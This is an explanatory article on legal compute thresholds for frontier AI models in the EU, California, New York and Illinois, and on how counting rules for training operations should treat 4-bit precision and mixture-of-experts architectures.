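# AI compute thresholds fixed in statute, with the counting rules left to an agency

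## Compute thresholds in law and who decides how to count

A compute threshold is a legal test that singles out artificial intelligence (AI) models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers whose models meet the test have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the European Union has set one at 10^25.

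*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, gives the usual reasons for basing the threshold on training compute. Models trained with more computation are generally more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and the expense of training keeps small companies and universities out of scope. The article treats the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger. It also cites estimates that better algorithms have effectively doubled the training budget every nine months, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model over time.

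A compute threshold needs a counting method, and engineers can count the same training run in several ways. A legislature can write the method into the statute, leave it to developers and courts, or hand it to an agency. Under delegated counting, a version of the last option, the statute fixes the number, which only the legislature can change, and an agency writes the rules on which operations count. An agency can revise its rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but changing the rules can change which models the law covers, much as changing the number would.

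### From parameters and tokens to a count

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. When the step uses floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, engineers call it a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The thresholds in this field apply to the total number of operations, which the journal article compares to the distance a car has traveled.

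For most language models, a short formula gives the total. These models consist of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. They process text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a word or part of one. A matrix with m rows and n columns has mn parameters. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2mn operations for the matrix. A whole model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token to produce its prediction, a step called the forward pass.

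Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error in the prediction. Here the computer goes through every matrix twice. It carries the error signal back to the preceding layer, at 2mn operations, and it calculates how the error depends on each parameter in the matrix, at another 2mn. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N operations per token. Adding the two passes and multiplying by the number of training tokens, D, gives the training compute, C:

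C ≈ 2ND + 4ND = 6ND

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations. That is 10% below the American threshold and nine times the European one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the same formula, with P in place of N, and a second method based on hardware use. In the second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, H100s, a common Nvidia training chip, run at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 25,000 chips would need about 84 days to perform the 9 × 10^25 operations of the hypothetical model. The two methods should roughly agree, so an auditor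 can check one against the other. The Commission accepts any method if, in the provider's best judgment, the true figure is within 30 percent of the reported estimate. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have a true total of 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, and its estimate would still be acceptable.

The formula is an approximation for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and it leaves out arithmetic that involves no parameters. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the main omission is attention, the step that compares each token with the tokens before it. Attention takes more arithmetic as the training passages get longer. The operation counts in *Scaling laws for neural language models*, the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula, imply that attention adds about L/(12w)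 to the formula's total, where L is the passage length in tokens and w is the width of the model's layers. With a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4 percent for passages of 8,192 tokens and about 67 percent for passages of 131,072 tokens. The larger addition would put the imagined model well past 10^26.

The Commission's footnote on this point seems to contain a slip. It applies the one-twelfth test to the model's total number of parameters, but the derivation uses the model's width. A model with a billion parameters would pass the footnote's test even with passages of a billion tokens, so the footnote would allow the short formula in cases where it undercounts badly. The practical effect is probably small, because providers can still use a fuller calculation and most training uses shorter passages.

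### The number, the unit and the counting rule

A threshold has three parts. The number is the figure in the statute, and the unit is what is being counted, here operations. The counting rule determines which operations count toward that figure, and with what weight.

The American wording comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. According to the journal article, the order set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. The California Legislature adopted the wording in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations."

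This phrase fixes the number but only partly defines the unit. It covers integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot escape the law by training in whole-number arithmetic. But it does not specify how many bits each number must have, so a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one both count as operations. It also does not specify how to count a fused multiply-add, a single chip instruction that performs a multiplication and an addition. Engineers normally count it as two operations, and the 6 in 6ND is based on that count. A developer who counted it as one would report a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations as 6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A court would probably side with the engineering convention, although the statute does not include it.

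Other legislatures have defined the unit differently. The original New York bill, as published by the New York State Senate, referred to "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples, which left room for other kinds. The EU's AI Act counts only floating-point operations, which Article 3(67) defines as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. An assignment stores a value. The Commission's own formula, 6ND, does not count assignments, so a literal reading of the Act would give a higher total.

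The bare phrase contains no counting rule. The journal article reports that there is no agreed way to measure training compute, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Under SB 53, the count must include the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and reinforcement learning is training by reward. If the developer of the imagined model uses another 1.5 × 10^25 operations on such stages, the total rises from 9 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. The model is then a frontier model under SB 53, which it would not be if only the pre-training run were counted.

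Even with that sentence, SB 53 does not specify whether the count includes computation used for generating training data with another model, for failed training runs, or for auxiliary models that score the main model's answers during training. These questions matter to a developer close to the threshold. They matter even before the model crosses it, because the statute also covers a person who has begun to train a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to do so.

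The European guidelines count training compute in two ways, so one model can have two correct figures under the same document. The AI Act has no figure for when a model is general-purpose, so the European Commission chose 10^23 operations as an indicative criterion. For most general-purpose models, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^25 operations, it uses cumulative counting, which adds up the stages that led to the model.

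### Who holds which power

In the European Union, the Commission holds almost all the power over the compute threshold and how compute is counted. Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations used in training. Models above it are presumed to carry "systemic risk," and their providers must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, although a provider can contest the classification. Article 51(3), as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Article 53(5) gives the Commission a separate power to set the methods for measuring and calculating compute.

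The power in Article 53(5) is limited to the technical documentation that providers must keep, which includes the computation used in training. A provider could therefore argue that a method adopted under it does not decide whether a model passes the threshold in Article 51(2). The legislature's guidance on what counts toward that threshold is in recital 111, which is explanatory and not binding by itself. Under the recital, cumulative computation covers activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

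The AI Act formally separates the compute threshold from the counting rules but gives the Commission control over both, unlike a statute that delegates only the counting rules. One advantage is that the Commission can openly raise the 10^25 threshold if it thinks the figure has become too low. An agency that controls only the counting rules would have to use those rules to get the same result.

California considered letting state officials set the compute threshold but decided against it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*, describes a version of that bill in which a new Frontier Model Division would have set the threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, still contained a similar power in July 2025. According to Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, the definition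 of a "large developer" would have started at 10^26 operations, and regulations from the Attorney General would have replaced that definition from January 2027. The Attorney General could not have extended the law to poorly funded developers, or to those well behind the frontier, without new legislation.

By September, the bill no longer gave the Attorney General the power to update the definitions by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology must instead advise the Legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify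 the answer. Bennett's analysis shows that nearly the same criteria had applied to the Attorney General's regulations.

SB 53's frontier-model chapter lets only the Office of Emergency Services make regulations, and only about which federal incident-reporting rules a developer may follow instead of California's. No agency can issue binding rules on what counts as an operation or which runs to add together, so the developer does the counting. If the Attorney General disagrees with the developer's count, he can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and a judge decides what the statute means.

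New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same compute threshold as SB 53 and the same sentence on later training, but it allocates authority differently. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the new version applies from January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, reports that the amendments removed a $100 million cost test and a clause covering models distilled from a frontier model, meaning models trained on its outputs. The amendments also created an office within the Department of Financial Services with broad authority to make rules implementing the Act, whereas California's law grants no similar authority.

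New York therefore comes closest among American jurisdictions to delegating the counting rules. Because the office must implement a threshold that lacks a full counting method, it can fairly claim the power to supply one. It cannot claim the power to replace 10^26 with another figure, and a rule that ignored fine-tuning would contradict the text. It can only recommend changes to the Act itself, in an annual report due from January 2028. However, the legislature gave the office a general power without specifically instructing it to write counting rules, so a developer could dispute whether the power extends that far.

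| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Unit | Floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations | Integer or floating-point operations |
| Counting rule in the legal text | "Cumulative" computation, with examples in recital 111 | Original run plus later training and modifications | Same as California |
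| Who can change the number | The Commission, by delegated act, or the EU legislature | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, with recommendations from the new office |
| Who can add counting rules | The Commission | The Legislature; courts interpret the text | The legislature, and arguably the new office under its general power |

Illinois has joined the other two states with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is administered by the state's emergency management and homeland security office. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original run and any material modifications to an earlier model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier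 AI* identifies the act as the first American law to require yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. The three states now share a threshold and much the same partial counting rule. If one of them wrote its own detailed rules, the same model could exceed the threshold in that state but not in the others.

A federal statute could prevent that. Cooley wrote in March 2026 that the states were acting in the absence of federal legislation, while the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program for advanced AI systems in the Department of Energy. It also uses a compute threshold of 10^26. Under a bill of this type, the threshold would stay fixed in statute only if the department's authority were limited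 to the counting method. If the department could also redefine an "advanced" system, it could change the threshold itself.

### Two detailed counting codes

Two public bodies have written rules for counting compute that go beyond a sentence or a recital. The more detailed rules are in the annex to the Commission's guidelines of July 18, 2025. The annex covers synthetic data, merged models, distillation, numerical precision and the permitted margin of error, and it lists kinds of computation a provider may leave out.

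The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the European Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and its power to impose fines began on August 2, 2026, so a provider that counts differently may have to defend its method in court. The Commission has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines, and it warns that the list of exclusions may change as technology does. It issued the guidelines without using either of its powers to adopt delegated acts, to which Parliament or the Council can object. It could therefore revise the counting rules without giving them that opportunity.

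The American counting rules come from export control. In January 2025 the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, added entry 4E091 to the list of goods and technology that need a license for export. The entry covered the unpublished weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and technical notes explained what to count. The bureau, not Congress, set both the number and the counting method under a general export-control statute, which calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible enough to adapt.

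Exporters were to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Department of Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement staff not to apply it, and promised a formal notice of rescission in the Federal Register. The announcement did not itself remove the text from the regulations, but it meant that the license requirement for model weights was never enforced. The notes still show how an American agency drafts counting rules, but not how well such rules work when a developer has money at stake.

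In both codes the body that wrote the counting rules also had some power over the number: the Commission can amend it, and the bureau chose it. A legislature that wanted to hand over the counting and nothing else would need a clause of roughly this form:

> A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The agency shall determine by rule which operations count toward that number and with what weight, but may not change the number.

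## Numerical precision: whether a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one

If a statute leaves the counting rules to an agency, one of the agency's first decisions would be how to treat numerical precision, the number of bits that represent each number in a calculation. Training a dense model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations at any precision. But on recent chips, a 4-bit operation can take a quarter of the time of a 16-bit one, or less, and it uses much coarser numbers. The agency could count a 4-bit operation as a full operation or as a fraction of one, and that choice can determine whether the law applies to a large training run.

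### What fewer bits save

Four bits have 16 possible patterns, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. In the most common 4-bit training format, one bit holds the sign, two hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and one holds the fraction. The format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives, so 2.4 rounds to 2 and 2.6 rounds to 3.

Many numbers in a model are far smaller than 0.5, so engineers divide them into blocks and give each block a shared scaling factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version, in which each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit factor and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit factor. If the largest value in a block is 0.03, a factor of 0.005 lets the chip store it as 6, and a stored 1 means 0.005. Another format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as block factors, which makes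 the rounding worse.

Developers accept the rounding because lower-precision training is faster. They moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training years ago, and NVIDIA describes 8-bit training as widely adopted. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, matrix multiplication runs up to twice as fast with 8-bit inputs as with 16-bit ones, and up to four or six times as fast with 4-bit inputs, depending on the chip. The 4-bit values also need about half the memory of 8-bit ones.

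A complete training run gains much less than these peak speeds imply. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model, reports a speedup of about 20 percent over 16-bit training. The model's developers ran the supported matrix multiplications at 4 bits but kept the weights at 16 bits and a master copy at 32. A larger model would probably gain more, because matrix multiplication takes up more of its running time.

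### What fewer bits cost in quality

Researchers usually measure how much lower precision harms a model by comparing its loss, or average prediction error, with that of a similar model trained at higher precision. At 8 bits the difference can be close to zero. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports almost identical loss curves at 8 and 16 bits for a 1.5-billion-parameter model given 160 billion tokens of further training. *Apertus* (2025) describes a less successful attempt, in which engineers switched an 8-billion-parameter model to 8-bit arithmetic after about 8 trillion tokens. Training stayed stable for another 300 billion tokens, then the loss rose sharply and they abandoned the change. They later got more stable results by altering the model's design.

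Most of the large 4-bit results come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. After the 2025 paper, it published *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of a model family, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on the family's largest member. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026), a collaboration between NVIDIA and outside researchers, compared several 4-bit methods with 16-bit training. The table gives the main results. "Active" parameters are the ones used for a single token in a model that does not use all its parameters at once.

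| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Full 8-bit run | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% near the end |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion active | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | Under 0.6% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | 16-bit run | Under 0.81% |
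| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Short 16-bit branches | Under 0.4% on average |

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks because NVIDIA did not train a second 550-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Instead, it copied the model at three points during training, switched each copy to 16 bits and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The comparison shows how much a late switch would help, which NVIDIA treats as a stand-in for a full 16-bit run.

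Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a bigger increase in loss in a large test outside NVIDIA, described in *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining*. They trained a 124-billion-parameter model at Ant Group and measured 1.73 percent extra loss with the usual 4-bit format, which they attributed to the uneven spacing of the format's values. Everything from 1.75 to 2.5 rounds to 2, so numbers in that range shrink slightly on average, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. With evenly spaced values and wider use of a technique that spreads out extreme numbers, the extra loss fell to 1.39 percent.

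In these projects, "4-bit training" means that most, but not all, of the training is done in 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15 percent of the layers at 16 bits. When they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

All these runs are also well below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Applied to active parameters, the formula gives *Nemotron 3 Ultra* about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, one-fifteenth of the threshold. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, it fell from under 1 percent at 3 billion active parameters to under 0.6 percent at 8 billion. It may therefore be small at the threshold, but that is an extrapolation.

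### Three ways to count one run

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with a trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, entirely at 4 bits. The formula gives 3 × 10^26 operations.

The simplest rule is to count all operations equally. Paragraph 125 of the European Commission's guidelines does this, counting operations "independently of floating-point precision." Under this rule, the total stays at 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold.

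Even this rule leaves room for a mistake in the hardware method, because a chip has a different peak speed at each precision and the Commission does not specify which one to enter. The utilization rate and the peak speed have to refer to the same precision. If a provider measured utilization against the 4-bit peak but multiplied by the 16-bit peak, it would report 7.5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 operations on Blackwell chips instead of 3 × 10^26, an error far outside the permitted 30 percent.

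Another approach is to weight each operation by its bit length, as American chip controls do. The Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and it revised the technical criteria in 2023. The revised controls rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because each step is usually counted as two operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. The score uses speeds for ordinary dense matrices, not the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for sparse ones.

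TPP measures a chip's speed, but an agency could apply the same weighting to a training total. The statutory threshold is in operations, not bits, so the agency would first have to choose a reference precision, R. Each b-bit operation would then count as b/R operations. With a 16-bit reference, the 3 × 10^26 operations at 4 bits count as 7.5 × 10^25, and the model falls below the threshold. With an 8-bit reference, they count as 1.5 × 10^26, and the law covers the model.

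The reference also affects developers who never use low precision. If R is 8, every 16-bit operation counts as two. The model from the previous section, with 9 × 10^25 operations, would then count as having 1.8 × 10^26 and become a frontier model, so the agency may in effect have changed the threshold.

The remaining option is to weight operations by their measured effect on the model. Some proposed scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from the size of a training run, also account for precision. In one, as Agrusa and colleagues summarize it, rounding errors in the forward pass reduce the useful number of parameters (N), and biased errors in the backward pass reduce the useful amount of data (D). An agency could therefore replace 6ND with 6 × (aN) × (bD), where a and b are fractions that researchers estimate by experiment.

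The published loss figures can be roughly converted into compute using the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, in which loss is roughly inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. A model with 1.2 percent extra loss then performs like one trained with about 1.27 times less compute, since 1.012^(1/0.05) is about 1.27. For 0.4 percent extra loss, the factor is about 1.08. The 3 × 10^26 operations would therefore count as roughly 2.4 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^26.

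| Counting rule | 3 × 10^26 operations at 4 bits | 9 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All operations equal | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Bit length, 16-bit reference | 7.5 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Bit length, 8-bit reference | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Measured quality, 16-bit baseline | About 2.4 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |

With a 16-bit reference, the 4-bit run gets a lower count than a run with less than a third as many operations, although it would probably produce the better model. On Kaplan's curve, 4-bit training would have to raise loss by about 7 percent, several times the increase found in these experiments, for a 4-bit operation to be worth only a quarter of a 16-bit one. But the curve may understate how much effective compute very large models lose by using 4-bit operations. Later scaling laws include a floor below which loss cannot fall, and close to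 that floor a small difference in loss represents much more compute.

### Mixed formats, scaling factors and integers

Real training runs combine several precisions. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens, lists most of the model's matrix layers at 4 bits, one type at 8 bits, and the attention projections, the embeddings and the final 15 percent of the network at 16 bits. This mix does not affect the total if all operations count equally, but if they are weighted by bit length, it can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If 15 percent of the operations in the 3 × 10^26 example were at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the total in 16-bit equivalents would be about 1.09 × 10^26 instead of 7.5 × 10^25. That would put the model over the threshold, as would any 16-bit share above 11 percent.

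Precision can also change during a training run. The Dory model's developers used 4 bits for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then continued at 16 bits, on a schedule that ends at 6 trillion tokens. An auditor who had to weight operations by bit length would need records of the precision used in every layer at every stage.

A single step can also involve several bit lengths. Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers but add up the products at 32 bits. If the agency weighted the multiplication and the addition separately, the average would be 18 bits, more than the 16-bit reference. The chip controls avoid this by counting only the bit length of the multiplication's inputs, or the longer length if the two differ. Under that rule, the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit values, would be performing 8-bit operations. This matches current hardware, which runs these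 multiplications no faster than those with two 8-bit inputs. DeepSeek reports the compute needed to run the model in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs," so at least one developer already converts to an 8-bit reference, though not for training.

Some 4-bit research only simulates 4-bit arithmetic. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, NVIDIA's earlier experiments rounded numbers to 4-bit values and then multiplied them at 16 bits. The experiment in *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) also simulated the format, and it used twice as many machines as the 16-bit comparison run. A bit-length rule would have to specify that operations count at the precision of the actual multiplication. Otherwise a developer could count 16-bit work at the lower 4-bit rate.

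Shared scaling factors are a smaller problem. An 8-bit factor shared by 16 values adds half a bit to each, so NVIDIA's format uses about 4.5 bits per value, and MXFP4 uses 4.25. Counting these extra bits would raise the example's total in 16-bit equivalents from 7.5 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^25 for NVIDIA's format or 8.0 × 10^25 for MXFP4, both still below the threshold. Applying the factors also takes arithmetic that 6ND omits. With one factor for each of the two inputs, a block of 16 needs two multiplications on top of its 32 operations, or about 6 percent more. An agency could exclude these steps and use the nominal bit length.

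The distinction between integer and floating-point operations matters more in Europe than in the United States, because the American statutes cover both. The evenly spaced format that Zhao and colleagues recommend can be built as a floating-point format or as a 4-bit integer format with much the same values. A European provider that chose the integer version could argue that its multiplications do not count because they are not floating-point operations, and the Commission's paragraph on precision mentions only floating-point operations. The Commission could reply that the scaling factors are still floating-point numbers, and that the AI Act counts any operation "involving" such numbers.

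### Incentives and the statutory wording

Counting 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally gives developers a slight reason to stay at higher precision. A company trying to stay just under 10^26 operations would get a somewhat better model from 16-bit operations than from the same number of 4-bit ones. But the matrix multiplications could take four to six times as long, so few companies would find this worthwhile. More importantly, developers with smaller budgets can cross the threshold as precision falls. Chips that can perform 5 × 10^25 operations in three months at 16 bits could in principle perform 2 × 10^26 at 4 bits in the same time.

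Bit-length weighting with a 16-bit reference has the opposite effect. A developer that moves from 16 to 4 bits can perform four times as many operations without increasing its count, with perhaps 1 percent more loss. The best defense of the rule is that it tracks hardware use, since equal chip time gives an equal count on a chip that runs four times faster at 4 bits. This defense is weaker for chips with a sixfold gain, and it fails for a run like Dory's, which would get a much lower count for a 20 percent saving in time.

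Quality weighting would be neutral if the weights were right, but developers would supply most of the evidence for them. A full-scale comparison at 16 bits could cost more than the model itself, and a developer that reported a larger loss would get a larger discount. The weights would also depend on the test used. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter experiment, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62 percent. On coding tests, the 4-bit model averaged 56.67 percent and the 8-bit model 59.52 percent. The weights would also need updating whenever someone found a better training method. Zhao's improvement alone would raise the count in the example from about 2.1 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^26.

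The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is best read as counting a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, because it sets no bit length and gives no conversion between bit lengths. The mention of integers supports this reading, since integer arithmetic in AI usually uses 8 bits or fewer. When the federal government wanted bit length to matter in its chip controls, it included bit length in the formula.

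The drafters could have named a precision and did not. This weakens the case for reading 10^26 as 16-bit operations, though an agency could argue that "operation" is a technical term and that 16-bit arithmetic was the norm when the Biden order introduced the figure in 2023. New York's new office could probably adopt equal counting as a clarification of the existing text, but a discount for 4-bit operations would be hard to justify under its general rulemaking power. Quality weighting departs even further from the text, because it replaces a count of operations with an estimate of how good the model is. An agency would need express authority for either kind of weighting, such as the words "with what weight" in the model clause.

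## Sparse and mixture-of-experts models: which operations were performed

The formula 6ND assumes a dense model, but many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters (the active ones) for each token. The three models compared below have 18 to 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, so if an agency used the wrong count for N, its compute estimate would be off by the same factor.

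### How a router chooses experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, a group of matrices that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router to choose among them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a layer with 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. Each token goes through four steps:

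1. The router compares the token's current representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, with a reference list for each routed expert. The comparison gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores. During training it also adds a small bonus to the scores of underused experts, which spreads the work evenly.
3. Those eight experts and the shared expert process the token. The other 248 perform no arithmetic for it.
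4. The layer weights the eight outputs by their scores, adds them to the shared expert's output and the token's original representation, and passes the sum on.

Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or about 44 million parameters. At two operations per parameter, the nine experts used for the token perform about 790 million operations, whereas all 257 would perform about 23 billion. The router's comparisons add less than 4 million.

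The backward pass also skips the 248 idle experts, because they had no effect on the prediction and there is no error to trace through them. It takes about four operations per active parameter, which brings the total for both passes to about six, as in a dense model.

All the experts are still trained, because different tokens go to different experts. If the load is even, each routed expert processes one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Using total parameters in the formula would count every routed expert as if it had processed all 14.8 trillion.

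The rest of the network, including attention, processes every token. The name Mixtral-8x7B suggests 56 billion parameters, but the model's eight experts share the other parts of the network. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging mixture-of-experts models, gives its total as 46.7 billion, of which 13 billion are active.

### Active and total parameters

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. With active parameters, the formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. With total parameters, it gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

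The gap is wider in both models described in *DeepSeek-V4*. DeepSeek released the models and their weights in 2026. V4-Pro has 384 routed experts per layer, and the router picks six.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Count by active | Count by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
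| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

V4-Pro's pre-training compute is three times California's threshold for a frontier model when calculated from total parameters, but less than a tenth of that threshold and 3 percent below the European one when calculated from active parameters.

Counting every operation run during training could close that small gap. DeepSeek trains its models with an extra module that predicts one more token ahead, and it can discard the module afterwards. The matrix sizes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* add up to 671 billion parameters without the module, so the published figures exclude it. Counting it would add about 4 percent to V3's training operations. A similar addition would put V4-Pro just above 10^25, before any fine-tuning.

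The European Commission's guidelines offer their version of the formula, in which P is the "total number of model parameters," only for "some dense" language models. For other neural networks, they give a more general rule, which multiplies the number of full passes made in training by the operations performed in each. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, those are the operations of the active parameters. Counting total parameters instead would put DeepSeek-V3 well over the European threshold.

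*Training compute thresholds*, an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), is more explicit. It recommends counting only the experts that the router activates, and it defines N in the formula as the parameters active in each forward pass. The Commission could remove the doubt by adding that definition to its own formula.

The American statutes lead to the same answer. Their thresholds are based on the number of operations a developer used to train the model, and an idle expert adds none to that number. New York's new office could therefore adopt a rule based on active parameters as a clarification of the statute. A rule based on total parameters would count operations that were never performed.

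### Estimating from the architecture or from the hardware

The counts in the table come from the models' architecture. The guidelines write their other method, based on hardware use, as:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters), L is the time they are used in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed, and U is the average share of that peak achieved. If the developer uses several kinds of chip, H is a weighted average. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

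DeepSeek's hardware records confirm that active parameters are the right basis. The company reports 2.664 million H800 chip-hours of pre-training, so N × L is about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that figure gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. The H800, an export version of the H100, has a peak of about 989 trillion at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, the precision of most of V3's matrix multiplications. The chips therefore ran at roughly 17 percent of their 8-bit peak. They could not have performed 6.0 × 10^25 operations in the same time, because each chip would have needed to run at more than three times its 8-bit peak.

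The result also depends heavily on U. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 50 percent of the 8-bit peak would get 9.5 × 10^24, nearly three times the architectural estimate. Mixture-of-experts models can be harder to run efficiently because experts sit on different chips and tokens have to be sent between them. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for that traffic.

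Some ways of measuring U make the hardware method less independent than it looks. Engineers often report model FLOP utilization, which compares the tokens processed per second with the number the chips could process at peak speed. They calculate that peak number from the operations per token, which come from the architecture. If a developer used total instead of active parameters, the error would pass into U and then into C. The mistake would be obvious with DeepSeek-V3, because U would exceed 300 percent. In a model with only twice as many total as active parameters, U might rise from 25 to 50 percent and look normal. For an independent check, an auditor needs utilization from the chips' own counters.

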